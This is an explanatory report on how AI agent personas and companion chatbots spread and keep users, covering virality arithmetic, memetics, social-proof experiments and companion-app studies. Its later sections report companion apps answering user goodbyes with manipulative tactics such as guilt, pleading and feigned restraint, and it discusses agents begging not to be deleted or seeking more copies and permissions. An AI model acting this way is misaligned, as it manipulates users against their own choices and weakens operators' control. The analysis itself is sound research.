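# AI agents that spread by appealing to the people who run them

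## What an agent can gain from the people who run it

In late January 2026, the free program OpenClaw became a craze on social media. It connects a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to a person's files and software. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a reporter found that the user picks a name and a personality for it during set-up. Many users ran it on a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop computer, and left the machine on day and night. Mac minis then sold out, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

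OpenClaw is a program for running AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. Each agent normally has an operator, the person who installs it, pays for its computing and sets what it may do. The question is whether agents, or the text they produce, can gain more copies, more computing or more permissions because people find them novel, grow attached to them or see others using them. "Gain" is used here as it is when a song gains listeners, and doesn't imply that the agent wants any of these things.

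### The parts of an agent

An agent has four main parts, and they differ a good deal in how easily an ordinary user can copy them.

| Part | What it is | Can an ordinary user copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The large file of numbers that makes up the trained model | Usually not. Companies keep the weights of the strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a large one needs expensive hardware. |
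| The program around the model | Software that sends text to the model, carries out the resulting actions and stores the results | Yes, if it is open source, as OpenClaw is |
| Persona files | Short text files that hold the agent's character, memory and instructions | Yes, in seconds |
| Accounts | Logins, access keys and payment details | The operator can pass them on, but the bank or the mail provider can cancel them |

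The persona files make one agent recognisably different from another. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that start every session by reading a file called SOUL.md, which sets out their personality, values and communication style. Two OpenClaw agents on the same model can differ only in their persona files and accounts. People who copy an agent therefore seldom copy a model. They move a few small text files to another machine, download the public program and pay for access to the same model or a different one.

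People already offer such files to each other. The *AI Persona OS* listing on ClawHub, a site where OpenClaw users share add-ons, advertises a gallery of 24 ready-made personalities, an interview that produces a custom SOUL.md in about ten minutes, and a way to blend two personalities. The listing is its maker's promotion, so it is evidence that personalities are on offer, but not of how many people took one.

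### Copies, computing and permissions

A new copy is another running agent with the same persona files, or a stored set of files from which someone could start one. Computing means machine time, memory and paid use of a model. An agent gains computing when, for example, someone leaves a Mac mini on all night for it. Permissions are what the agent is allowed to access or do without asking, such as reading mail, running commands or spending money.

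An agent often gets one of these gains without the others. Someone who pays a monthly fee for the same chatbot persona for three years gives it a lot of computing but no second copy, while a craze can produce thousands of copies that their owners abandon within a week. Permissions are unusual because an agent can use them to get the other gains. An agent with a credit card can pay for more computing, and one with access to its operator's cloud account may be able to start another copy there.

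An agent spreads by appeal when someone with the right to install the program, pay the bill or open the account decides to do so. A computer worm, by contrast, gets into a machine through a flaw in its software, without the owner's consent. Agents that copy themselves to a new server without anyone's consent are a separate danger.

Deception blurs the line between spreading by consent and spreading by breaking in. In *The Power of the Meme Meme*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (1997), one of the main advocates of the theory of memes, gives an early example from email. A stranger warned her that a message titled "Penpal Greetings" would wipe her hard drive and then send itself to everyone in her address book. There was no such virus. Blackmore points out that the warning itself spread, because kind people forwarded it to protect their friends. Nobody broke into anything, and each recipient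 could have stopped the chain by doing nothing. This report counts such cases as spread by consent, though consent that depends on a falsehood is worth little morally. Consent also has limits, so an operator who lets an agent read mail has not thereby agreed to let it reply.

### Why people say yes

Novelty-seeking is the willingness to try something because it is new. Attachment is an emotional bond that makes losing the persona painful to the user. Social proof is the tendency to treat other people's choices as evidence that something is good.

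Social proof is closely related to what researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how habits and ideas change as people learn from one another, call conformist bias. This is a tendency to adopt whatever is most common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* sets out Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's argument that this is often a sensible rule: a newcomer who eats what the locals eat is less likely to be poisoned. Richerson and Boyd also describe a prestige bias, in which people copy those who seem successful because it is easier to see who succeeds than to see why. Fieldwork in Fiji by Joseph Henrich and James Broesch suggests that people apply it loosely. Islanders with a reputation for growing yams were also more likely to be asked for advice about fishing. If that carries over, a famous programmer's enthusiasm for an agent could persuade people to give it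 their mail and bank details, even though the programmer may know no more about those matters than they do. The evidence for conformist bias is less settled, and the philosopher Tim Lewens has argued that the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Conformity alone cannot start an agent's spread. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) describes a simple model in which two variants are equal except that each holds the other back in proportion to its own numbers. Whichever variant is ahead drives out the other. In that model, a new agent with forty users would always lose to a more popular rival, so something else has to bring in the early users. Novelty is an obvious candidate.

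Something similar happened in nineteenth-century Italy, where women went from having about five children on average to about two. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman calculated that the preference for small families could have become the norm only if women were willing to adopt it while it was still rare among the people they knew. A habit can spread widely even though it leaves its adopters with fewer descendants, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is good for them, by that measure or by others.

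### How far word of mouth carries

Marketers measure this kind of growth with the viral coefficient, the average number of new users whom each user brings in:

K = i × c

Here i is the number of people each user tells and c is the share of them who adopt. The idea comes from epidemiology, where the corresponding figure is the number of people one patient infects.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 users and each of them tells five people. If 10% of those people adopt it, each user brings in an average of 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 new users, so K is 0.5. The original users bring in 500 more, who bring in 250, who bring in 125, and the total levels off near 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2,000. If 25% adopt it, K is 1.25 and each round is larger than the last, with 1,250 new users in the first, about 1,560 in the second and about 1,950 in the third. After ten rounds, about 42,600 people have adopted the agent, and growth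 continues until few people are left who haven't heard of it.

The dividing line is K = 1, which in this example means an adoption rate of 20%. Close to that line, small differences in appeal have large effects. At 19%, the total has a ceiling of 20,000, ten times as high as at 10%. A slightly more charming persona or a slightly better installer could account for a difference of that size.

K doesn't measure how long each round takes. Ten rounds take ten days if people tell their friends the same evening, and ten months if they wait a month. K also leaves out departures, which is where attachment matters most. The agent that stopped at 2,000 users would have about 560 left after a year if 10% gave it up each month, and about 1,570 if attachment reduced that to 2%. In this example, attachment nearly triples the number of people still paying for the agent's computing without bringing in anyone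 new.

### Selection without intention

The same arithmetic applies when several personas compete. Suppose two personas start with equal numbers, and people copy one more often, so that the ratio between them grows by 10% each week. After a year the ratio is 1.1^52, or about 142 to 1. No one has to plan this, and the operators need not have compared the two personas or known that both existed. Neither persona has to contain any instruction about spreading. A friendlier greeting in one of the files would be enough if it made people a little more likely to pass the file on.

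The calculation assumes that personas meet the conditions for Darwinian selection, which Claidière and his co-authors list as variation, heritability and differences in fitness. For personas, this means that different versions must exist, copies must keep the feature that made the original popular, and that feature must continue to make people copy it.

Variation is easy, since anybody can edit a text file. Unfaithful copying can erase the popular persona's advantage. If a tenth of its copies lose the crucial feature every week, its weekly growth relative to the rival is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and it ends the year behind, at about 0.6 to 1. The steady advantage is the most doubtful of the three. An advantage that comes from novelty will fade, and if it lasts only ten weeks, the final ratio is about 2.6 to 1. Companies also replace their models, and a file that worked well with one model may work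 badly with the next. The figure of 142 to 1 is an illustration of what a small difference can do if nothing disturbs it, not a forecast.

### Memes, and Sperber's objection

The biologist Richard Dawkins is the best-known source of the idea that selection could act on culture in this way. He argued that genes are only one example of a replicator, something that gets copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) proposed that human culture contains another, which he named the "meme". His examples include tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots. On this view, a meme does well if it lasts, produces many copies and is copied accurately. He attributed the long success of belief in God to its "great psychological appeal", such as the comfort it offers about injustice and death, and declined to look for a benefit to the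 believers' genes.

Dawkins used "selfish meme" as shorthand for the idea that the memes we see around us tend to be those whose effects got them copied. Blackmore likewise holds that any statement about what memes "want" must translate into one about which memes are more likely to survive. Her plainest example is a chain letter she received as a child, which promised many postcards (the bait) and told her to send the letter to six more people (the hook). People presumably threw away letters without those features and forgot them.

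Memetics, the study of memes, has had more success with the public than with scientists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it never became well established in research. One complaint is that it explains very little. Saying that a fashion spread because it was a fit meme doesn't explain what made it fit, and the answer has to come from ordinary psychology. The complaint is fair, and it is a good reason to ask whether a particular persona spread through novelty, attachment or social proof instead of just calling it "fit".

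The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a deeper problem in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argued that a cultural item can closely resemble an earlier one, and owe its existence to it, without being a copy of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a guest who eats a slice of Victoria sponge, likes it and bakes one at home. The cake reminded him of a recipe he already knew, so he didn't have to work it out from the taste. Sperber thought that most culture spreads this way, with people rebuilding an idea from what is already in their minds and getting similar results because their minds are similar.

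*Gene and Meme* (Blackmore, 2024) recounts a test in which each person in a chain copies the previous person's drawing. A random scribble gets steadily worse along the chain, but people keep turning a slightly crooked five-pointed star back into a proper one, because they recognise it and draw the star they know. Dawkins took this as a sign that copying can correct its own errors, while Sperber thought it showed that nobody was really copying. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) treats the dispute as one within a broadly Darwinian field, over how far people preserve what they receive and how far they create it afresh.

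Part of this objection does not apply to text files and prompts. A user who copies a SOUL.md file does not need to understand it, remember it or be good at imitation, because the computer reproduces every character. Blackmore distinguishes copying a product from copying the instructions for it. Someone who hears a song and sings it copies the product, mistakes included. A factory that makes discs from a master works from instructions, so a scratch on one disc never reaches the next. Persona files are like the master disc. The person decides whether to copy them, and the machine makes the copy accurate, which is close to what the 142-to-1 calculation requires.

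The rest of the objection still stands, because a model has to turn the text into behaviour. A three-sentence prompt specifies very little of a character, and the model fills in the rest from its training, so the prompt is like the slice of cake. A simple test of how much of a persona is in the text is to give the same text to a different model. If the character changes beyond recognition, most of it was in the original model's weights. A persona defined by a long file of memories and detailed instructions should change less than one defined by a short prompt. Users also rewrite and merge what they copy, as the ClawHub listing encourages them to do, and after a few rounds it may be impossible to tell which persona descends from which.

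Anyone who counts copies may see a variant become more common even though it reproduces itself no faster than its rival. Claidière and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example, two pronunciations of the word "data". Suppose each "dah-ta" that people hear leads them to say "dah-ta" five more times and "day-ta" four times. Each "day-ta" leads to five more of its own kind but only 0.1 of the other, because "day-ta" fits English better. Both pronunciations reproduce themselves at the same rate, so neither has a selective advantage as a replicator. But "day-ta" rises from one utterance in a thousand to 86%, mostly because people who hear "dah-ta" often say "day-ta". Claidière and colleagues call this attraction, and they treat selection as a special case of it.

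A type of persona could become common among chatbots in the same way, if one widely used model tends to turn many different prompts into the same character. The type would then spread without anyone copying a particular persona. A rising count of similar personas is therefore compatible with selection but does not establish it. To establish selection, one would want evidence that users pass the text to one another and pass on some versions more often than others.

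### What could be driving the spread

An agent may gain copies, computing power or permissions because of its operator, the company behind the product, blind selection or an aim of its own. More than one of these causes can apply in the same case.

The operator's choices are often enough to explain what an agent gains. People copy an agent because it is useful or amusing, or because they hope to make money from it, and some openly set out to spread it. If a persona asks for donations because its operator wrote that instruction into its files, the request comes from the operator.

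A company, by contrast, can change a persona for all its customers in one afternoon, reward users who bring in friends, or train a model on ratings that favour flattery. If it sells subscriptions, it earns more when customers find it hard to leave. A change that reaches many unconnected users at once, soon after an update, would be a sign that the company caused it.

Blind selection works through people's choices without anyone choosing the outcome. Blackmore cites a study by Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry of the mass witch trials in the German city of Trier. They found that the trials were expensive, brought the persecutors no financial gain and spread misery through the whole community. They conclude that beliefs about witches had picked up features that kept the persecutions going, although no one had designed them to do so and no one substantially benefited. This is an interpretation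 of history, and others are possible, but it shows that a case for blind selection requires evidence that the spread served neither the people who took part nor anyone directing them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against describing such processes as ideas manipulating people. The progress of science can be described as theories competing for space in scientists' minds, or as scientists choosing the theories that explain more, and both descriptions fit the same events. The same is true of personas. Each operator who copies one may have a good reason, and that reason is no worse because a thousand such decisions together favoured the most endearing version.

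An aim of the agent's own is the hardest to establish. It would mean that the model picks actions because they lead to more copies, computing power or permissions, and tries something else when they fail. A persona begging its user not to delete it is far from enough to show this, because the model may be continuing a familiar kind of story about machines, the operator may have asked for the drama, or users may have shared only the prompts that produce moving pleas. Logs would be stronger evidence if they showed an agent being refused and then, without being told to, looking for another way to get the same thing.

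The cause of the spread also affects what could stop it. An operator can delete the files, and a company can change the product. Under blind selection, another persona can take the place of a popular one that is removed, unless the way people find and share personas changes. An agent with an aim of its own might try to get around the deletion.

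## How ordinary software and stories spread from person to person

Hotmail, a free email service that opened on 4 July 1996, is a classic example of software that spread through its own users. The company added an advertisement to the end of every message a user sent. According to *Turning Customers Into a Sales Force*, an article about the company's growth, the advertisement read "Get Your Private, Free Email", followed by Hotmail's web address. Recipients learned that the service existed and that somebody they knew was using it.

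The idea came from Tim Draper, one of Hotmail's first investors. Jurvetson and Draper (1997), in *Viral Marketing phenomenon explained*, recall that it was contentious because users might object to an advertisement inside their private mail. Draper wanted the line to begin with "P.S.", which would have made it look like the sender's own words, but Hotmail dropped the "P.S." and set the line apart from the message.

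In an updated version of the article, the two investors wrote that Hotmail had 12 million sign-ups in its first 18 months. It spent less than $500,000 on marketing, while its closest rival, Juno, spent over $20 million on advertising and had a fraction of the users. Hotmail also had "Free Email" buttons on several busy websites, but these brought in very few people by comparison. New users came in clusters. After one appeared in a university town or in India, many more from the same place soon followed.

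In its early months Hotmail doubled in size every month, so each user brought in about one more per month. It couldn't keep growing that fast, because nine more doublings from 12 million users would have given it 6.1 billion, roughly the world's population at the time. Microsoft (1999), which had bought the company, counted more than 30 million active members in February 1999, about a year after Hotmail reached 12 million users. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since people can sign up and never come back, but growth had clearly slowed to about two and a half times in a year.

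### Automatic notices and personal invitations

Nobody ran a version of Hotmail without the line for comparison, so the growth figures can't show how much the line contributed, and the investors who tell the story had a stake in the idea. In *Creating Social Contagion Through Viral Product Design*, Aral and Walker (2011) made this kind of comparison with a free Facebook app for sharing opinions about films. They recruited 9,687 users, mostly through advertisements, and randomly assigned each user one of three versions. The first sent nothing to the user's friends. The second automatically notified a random selection of friends when the user named a favourite film or wrote a review. The third also let users invite particular friends, with an optional personal message. The experiment ran for 44 days and covered the users' 1.4 million friends.

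Automatic notices raised the rate at which friends took up the app by 246% compared with a version that sent no messages. Adding invitations brought the increase to 344%.

| | Automatic notices | Personal invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 69,980 | 160 |
| Friends who clicked and installed the app | 666 | 16 |
| Installations per message | About 1% | 10% |

An invitation was about ten times as likely as a notice to lead to an installation. But invitations took effort, and the 4,682 people who could send them sent only 160. Notices took no effort from the user and brought in about forty times as many people. The 10% installation rate for invitations is rough, since it rests on 16 installations, and some of their advantage must come from users picking friends who already liked films.

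In total, 992 friends adopted the app, including some who had not clicked on any message. This was about one friend for every ten recruits, so the viral coefficient over those weeks was close to 0.1. Self-sustaining growth needs a coefficient of 1, so a product can still depend on advertising even after a feature more than quadruples its rate of adoption.

Aral and Walker also found that users with the invitation feature kept using the app more than those with the silent version, whereas the extra activity among users who had only notices faded. They think the most likely reason is that people used the app more when more of their friends had joined. If so, a friend whom someone deliberately invited may do more to keep people using an app than a friend who joined after a notice.

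### Following other people's choices

Hotmail's line was also an implicit endorsement, because the sender evidently thought the service good enough to use. The effect of such endorsements is hard to measure, since good products attract users anyway. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round the problem by running the same market several times.

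Researchers built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Their two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and similar people, and all download counts started at zero. The choices of the visitors who saw no counts gave a measure of each song's quality, or at least its appeal to that audience.

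Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and the flops smaller in all eight worlds of both experiments. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, measure this with Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when all songs are equally popular to 1 when one song takes every download. The coefficients ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 when the songs were in random order, and from 0.45 to 0.56 when the site listed them by popularity. Listing by popularity also raised the chance that a visitor would play the current favourite from about 20% to almost 50%. So a good part of the effect depended on how the site's operator chose to display the counts.

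The most popular songs differed from world to world. Duncan Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* (2007) that the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of the 48 among people choosing alone, came first in one world and 40th in another. The strongest songs always found some audience and the weakest never became big hits, but a song of middling quality could end up almost anywhere. The best songs' shares of downloads were the hardest to predict, because coming first brought so many extra downloads.

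Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people, most of them over 35. Inequality was much the same, but the worlds differed less from one another. These visitors played about seven songs each, compared with three or four for the earlier visitors, and Salganik and Watts suspect this made good songs less likely to go unnoticed. Luck seems to matter less when people try more of the available options.

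*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports an experiment with 12,207 people in which the researchers inverted a popularity ranking of songs and showed the false version to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs climbed back up the ranking.

A single false vote can be enough to start this process. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, in which 101,281 readers' comments were randomly assigned one false upvote, one false downvote or neither. The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. After five months, MIT News reported, these comments had average ratings 25% higher than the rest. False downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because other readers corrected them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence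 Bias*, adds that the false votes seem to have changed people's opinions, not just drawn in friendlier voters.

Readers followed the false upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of economics or IT. The reason isn't known, but readers who can judge a technical comment for themselves may rely less on strangers' votes. If so, programmers should also be harder to sway than music fans.

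Duan, Gu and Whinston (2009), in *Informational cascades and software adoption on the Internet*, found that people followed one another when choosing software. In an informational cascade, each person copies the people before them and ignores what they know themselves. This can be sensible for each individual and still lead everyone to an inferior program. Downloads jumped or dropped sharply when a program's place in the download ranking changed. Good user reviews made no difference to the top-ranked program but helped the others, more so the lower they ranked. People apparently needed no evidence beyond a program's first place. Because the researchers did not assign the rankings at random, they had to rule out other explanations statistically, so their evidence is weaker than that from the music market.

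### Disgust and novelty

Counts and rankings show people what others have chosen, but not why anyone passes things on. In *Emotional Selection in Memes* (2001), Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg studied urban legends, such as the one about a diner who finds something revolting in a fast-food meal. They asked whether such stories succeed because they seem true or useful, or because of the emotions they arouse.

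Their first study found that people were more willing to pass on more disgusting stories, even after allowing for how true the stories seemed. For the second, they wrote versions of the same legends with different levels of disgust, and people preferred to pass on the most disgusting version. Finally, they counted disgusting details in legends on the web and found that legends with more of them appeared on more urban-legend sites. The second study provides the strongest evidence because the plot stayed the same while the disgust changed. It measured only what people said they would pass on, but the website count suggests that people do spread more disgusting legends more widely.

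The best-known evidence on novelty comes from Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 retweet chains, involving some 3 million people, for stories that fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts sped up both kinds equally, so the difference came from human choices.

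Vosoughi, Roy and Aral suspected that false stories spread more because they were newer to the people who saw them. To test this, they compared the stories' topics with those of tweets that a sample of users had seen in the previous 60 days. The false stories were less like what the users had seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise. The replies also expressed more fear and disgust, which fits the findings on urban legends.

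Whether novelty *caused* the sharing is still in dispute, and Vosoughi, Roy and Aral did not claim that it did. They did not vary novelty while holding everything else constant. Someone who invents a story can make it frightening, disgusting and new at once, and any of these qualities could have led people to share it. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander used the same data to compare true and false stories that had reached equal numbers of people. Nearly all the differences in the shape of their spread disappeared. False stories seem to spread in the same way as true ones, but with a somewhat higher chance of being passed on at each step. Novelty could explain that higher chance, but so could any other source of extra appeal.

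A better test of novelty's effect would give people the same story and vary only whether they had heard something like it before. For now, the evidence that emotion makes people share is stronger than the evidence that novelty does. Novelty also depends on the listener, so an urban legend can circulate for decades because there is always somebody who hasn't heard it.

### Bought stars on GitHub

If popularity attracts users, developers have a reason to fake it. On GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, users can give a project a star to show approval or to bookmark it. Many developers consider the number of stars when choosing software, and some investors do the same when choosing companies. Sellers therefore offer stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

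For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 to find out how common this is. They looked for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. They also looked for groups of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same projects within the same 30 days, as a seller's accounts would have to do to deliver on time. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars.

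Fake accounts sometimes star famous projects as camouflage, so the researchers then kept only projects where a sudden burst of suspect stars made up a large part of the total. This left 3.81 million suspect stars on 18,617 projects. In July 2024, the worst month, such projects made up almost 17% of all projects that gained 50 or more stars. The method can still flag an innocent project, but the results look sound overall. By January 2025, 90% of the suspect projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of other projects.

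Most of the projects no longer online were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, judging by their names and by similar projects still online. Among the remaining projects that were not spam or malware, AI projects were the largest group, and some belonged to start-ups.

The fake stars did little for the projects that bought them. He and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars in the next month and 0.03% more in the month after that, but 0.04% fewer from then on. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more in the next month, and the association stayed positive. Few of the projects had an audience beyond GitHub either. Only 229 of them appeared in the public libraries from which programmers install code, and most of their packages there had no other listed package relying on them.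 These are correlations, so the fake stars may not have caused the later decline. A careless developer might both buy stars and neglect the software.

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) avoid that problem in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* by running an experiment. They bought stars for a random selection of new Python packages and detected no effect on downloads or any other sign of developer interest. In a second experiment, they inflated the packages' download counts and again detected no effect.

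The difference from the music market can be explained by what people were choosing. Visitors to the music website had all 48 songs in front of them and could try one in a few minutes, whereas a developer has to come across a new package before its stars can make any difference, and then has to rely on it. Shen and colleagues also bought stars on a modest scale. They warn that larger campaigns might work, as might campaigns aimed at AI coding agents, which may install packages with less human scrutiny. Even genuine stars, including OpenClaw's, are poor evidence of use.

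### What this predicts for agents

An agent should spread most easily if other people see it at work. An assistant that answers its operator's email or joins a group chat advertises itself every time it does its job, much as Hotmail did. One that tidies files on a home computer depends on its operator to mention it, and the film app's users seldom told others about the app.

Agents could change this balance, because they can write personal messages with almost no money or effort. If the film app had sent personal invitations instead of its 69,980 notices, and 10% of them had still succeeded, about 7,000 friends would have joined and the viral coefficient would have risen from 0.1 to roughly 0.7. That is still below 1, and the 10% rate is generous. An invitation is persuasive partly because a friend took the trouble to write it, and people would soon discover that agents were writing these.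 An agent also takes more money and effort to run than a free app. Most agents that depend on word of mouth alone are therefore likely to stay small.

A few agents will still become very popular, and the music market suggests that luck will play a large part in which ones. When people pick agents from a list ranked by popularity, a few early choices can put one of several equally good agents far ahead. A very bad agent is unlikely to win, but the winner may not be the most appealing. It is therefore risky to infer what people want from a famous agent's personality. It would be more informative to check whether the same kind of agent wins in communities that have little contact with each other, such as users in different countries.

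Faking popularity looks like a weak way to spread an agent among experienced programmers. It may work better on people who can't judge the software themselves, and better still if it gets the agent to the top of a widely read list.

Crazes should fade for several reasons. The people most likely to adopt an agent tend to do so early. Novelty wears off, and each imitation makes the next agent of the same kind look less new. A loss of popularity can also lead to further losses. Duan and her co-authors saw downloads drop when a program slipped down the ranking, and someone who installed an agent because everybody else had will have less reason to keep paying for it once people stop talking about it.

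People kept using Hotmail after the novelty wore off because it was useful and because leaving meant giving all their correspondents a new address. Jurvetson and Draper thought rapid growth was worthless unless customers stayed, and they recommended features that make it harder to leave, such as contact lists and calendars. An agent with a year of notes on its operator's work, family and habits is hard to give up for the same reason. After a craze, the copies most likely to keep running are those that are still useful and those whose operators would lose something by switching them off.

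## Companion apps and users who find it hard to leave

A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. Its users come for the persona, so they have something to lose from early on. Subscribers also pay to keep the persona running.

The user of a companion app does only part of an operator's job. They choose the persona and pay the company for it. The company runs the model on its own servers, decides what the persona may do, can change it at any time, and designs the product so that people will come back. When a companion keeps running because its user has grown fond of it, the company's choices are therefore the first explanation to consider.

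### How the apps keep people

A companion that remembers past conversations is hard to replace, as is an agent that keeps notes on its operator. A consistent personality also makes a companion harder to replace. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that people come to trust a companion because they know how it will react. Apps can also use phone notifications to start conversations that the user hadn't thought of having.

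Some companions also appear to need their users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on people who became emotionally dependent on Replika, a well-known companion app, and often felt that it had needs and emotions they had to look after. That feeling gives users a reason to open the app even when they want nothing from it.

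Replika lets people chat for free and charges for extras. When De Freitas and colleagues described it, a subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. At the monthly rate, someone who subscribed for three years would spend about $720. Subscribers could make the companion a partner or spouse, call it and meet it in virtual reality. They could also pay separately to change its looks and personality.

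An app's pricing affects how much the company gains from keeping users. The company benefits from keeping a monthly subscriber for as long as possible. A lifetime subscriber pays the price of 15 months upfront, and after that every conversation costs the company money unless the subscriber buys extras. Apps that show advertisements earn more when people use them for longer. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that companies have strong incentives to optimise what they can measure, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits.

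Even so, companion apps lose many users in the long run, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site with millions of characters written by its users. They reached 439 of them again about a year later, and 108 had stopped using the site. That is about 2.3% a month, a little more than the 2% in the earlier example of an agent whose users were attached to it. The rate is probably higher among all users, since everyone surveyed had already used the site for over a month and half had used it for over a year.

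People were much more likely to be using the chatbot a year later if it was already part of their everyday life. Those who used it mainly for companionship showed no such difference after the researchers controlled for how intensively they used it, so habit may keep people using a chatbot at least as well as affection does.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. Among the longest conversations, the share was more than half. A company that wants to keep users from leaving can therefore often tell when they are about to go.

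To see how companions respond, the researchers tested six popular apps and collected each one's replies to 200 farewells. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, so no real customers were leaving, although the paper's abstract uses the phrase "real farewells". After four exchanges, the companion received a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics they had identified by reading the material.

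On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none, and including it brings the average down to 31%.

The researchers then tried five of the tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Each person received, at random, either a plain goodbye or one of the five manipulative replies, and could then close the chat or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

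| Reply to the farewell | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
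| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea such as "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The remaining tactic, ignoring the farewell, made up 3%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

All five replies delayed people. The hint produced about 16 times as many messages as the plain goodbye, but it gained only 82 seconds. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in those, 75% of the participants repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

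Participants also rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after each of the five replies but not the extra time, as one would expect if people sent a short retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

This kind of analysis is fragile because people reported these feelings only afterwards, but another experiment with 1,160 people supports the point about curiosity. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so the most effective reply works without attachment. Pleading might work better on someone who has used a companion for years, but a single short chat can't test that.

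It isn't clear who, if anyone, designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they come from developers' instructions or from the way the models were trained. The two most common tactics in the apps were the two that delayed people least in the experiment, and pleading also made people want to quit. A company that had tested its replies carefully would probably have settled on the hint. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of the five apps and Chai had the lowest.

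Users write characters on Character.AI, and the researchers used popular ones that the app displayed. Clingy characters could have become popular because people chose them, without the company asking for them. The company would still be responsible for leaving them in place, and Flourish's record suggests that an app can do without clingy replies.

### The change to Replika

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered any advance with "let's change the subject".

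De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day. Positive posts rose from 24 to 60 a day, but many of these were jokes about the changed companions or fond memories of the old ones. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 0.1% to 3.3% of the total, and posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. In 40 of them, the writer was sad because they felt they had lost their Replika altogether.

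Negative posts did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal is the likely cause. The researchers accept that forum posts can't prove this, and upset users are the most likely to post, so they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. The mourning they expected averaged 8 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold, and 39 if it turned cold but they could go back to the old version.

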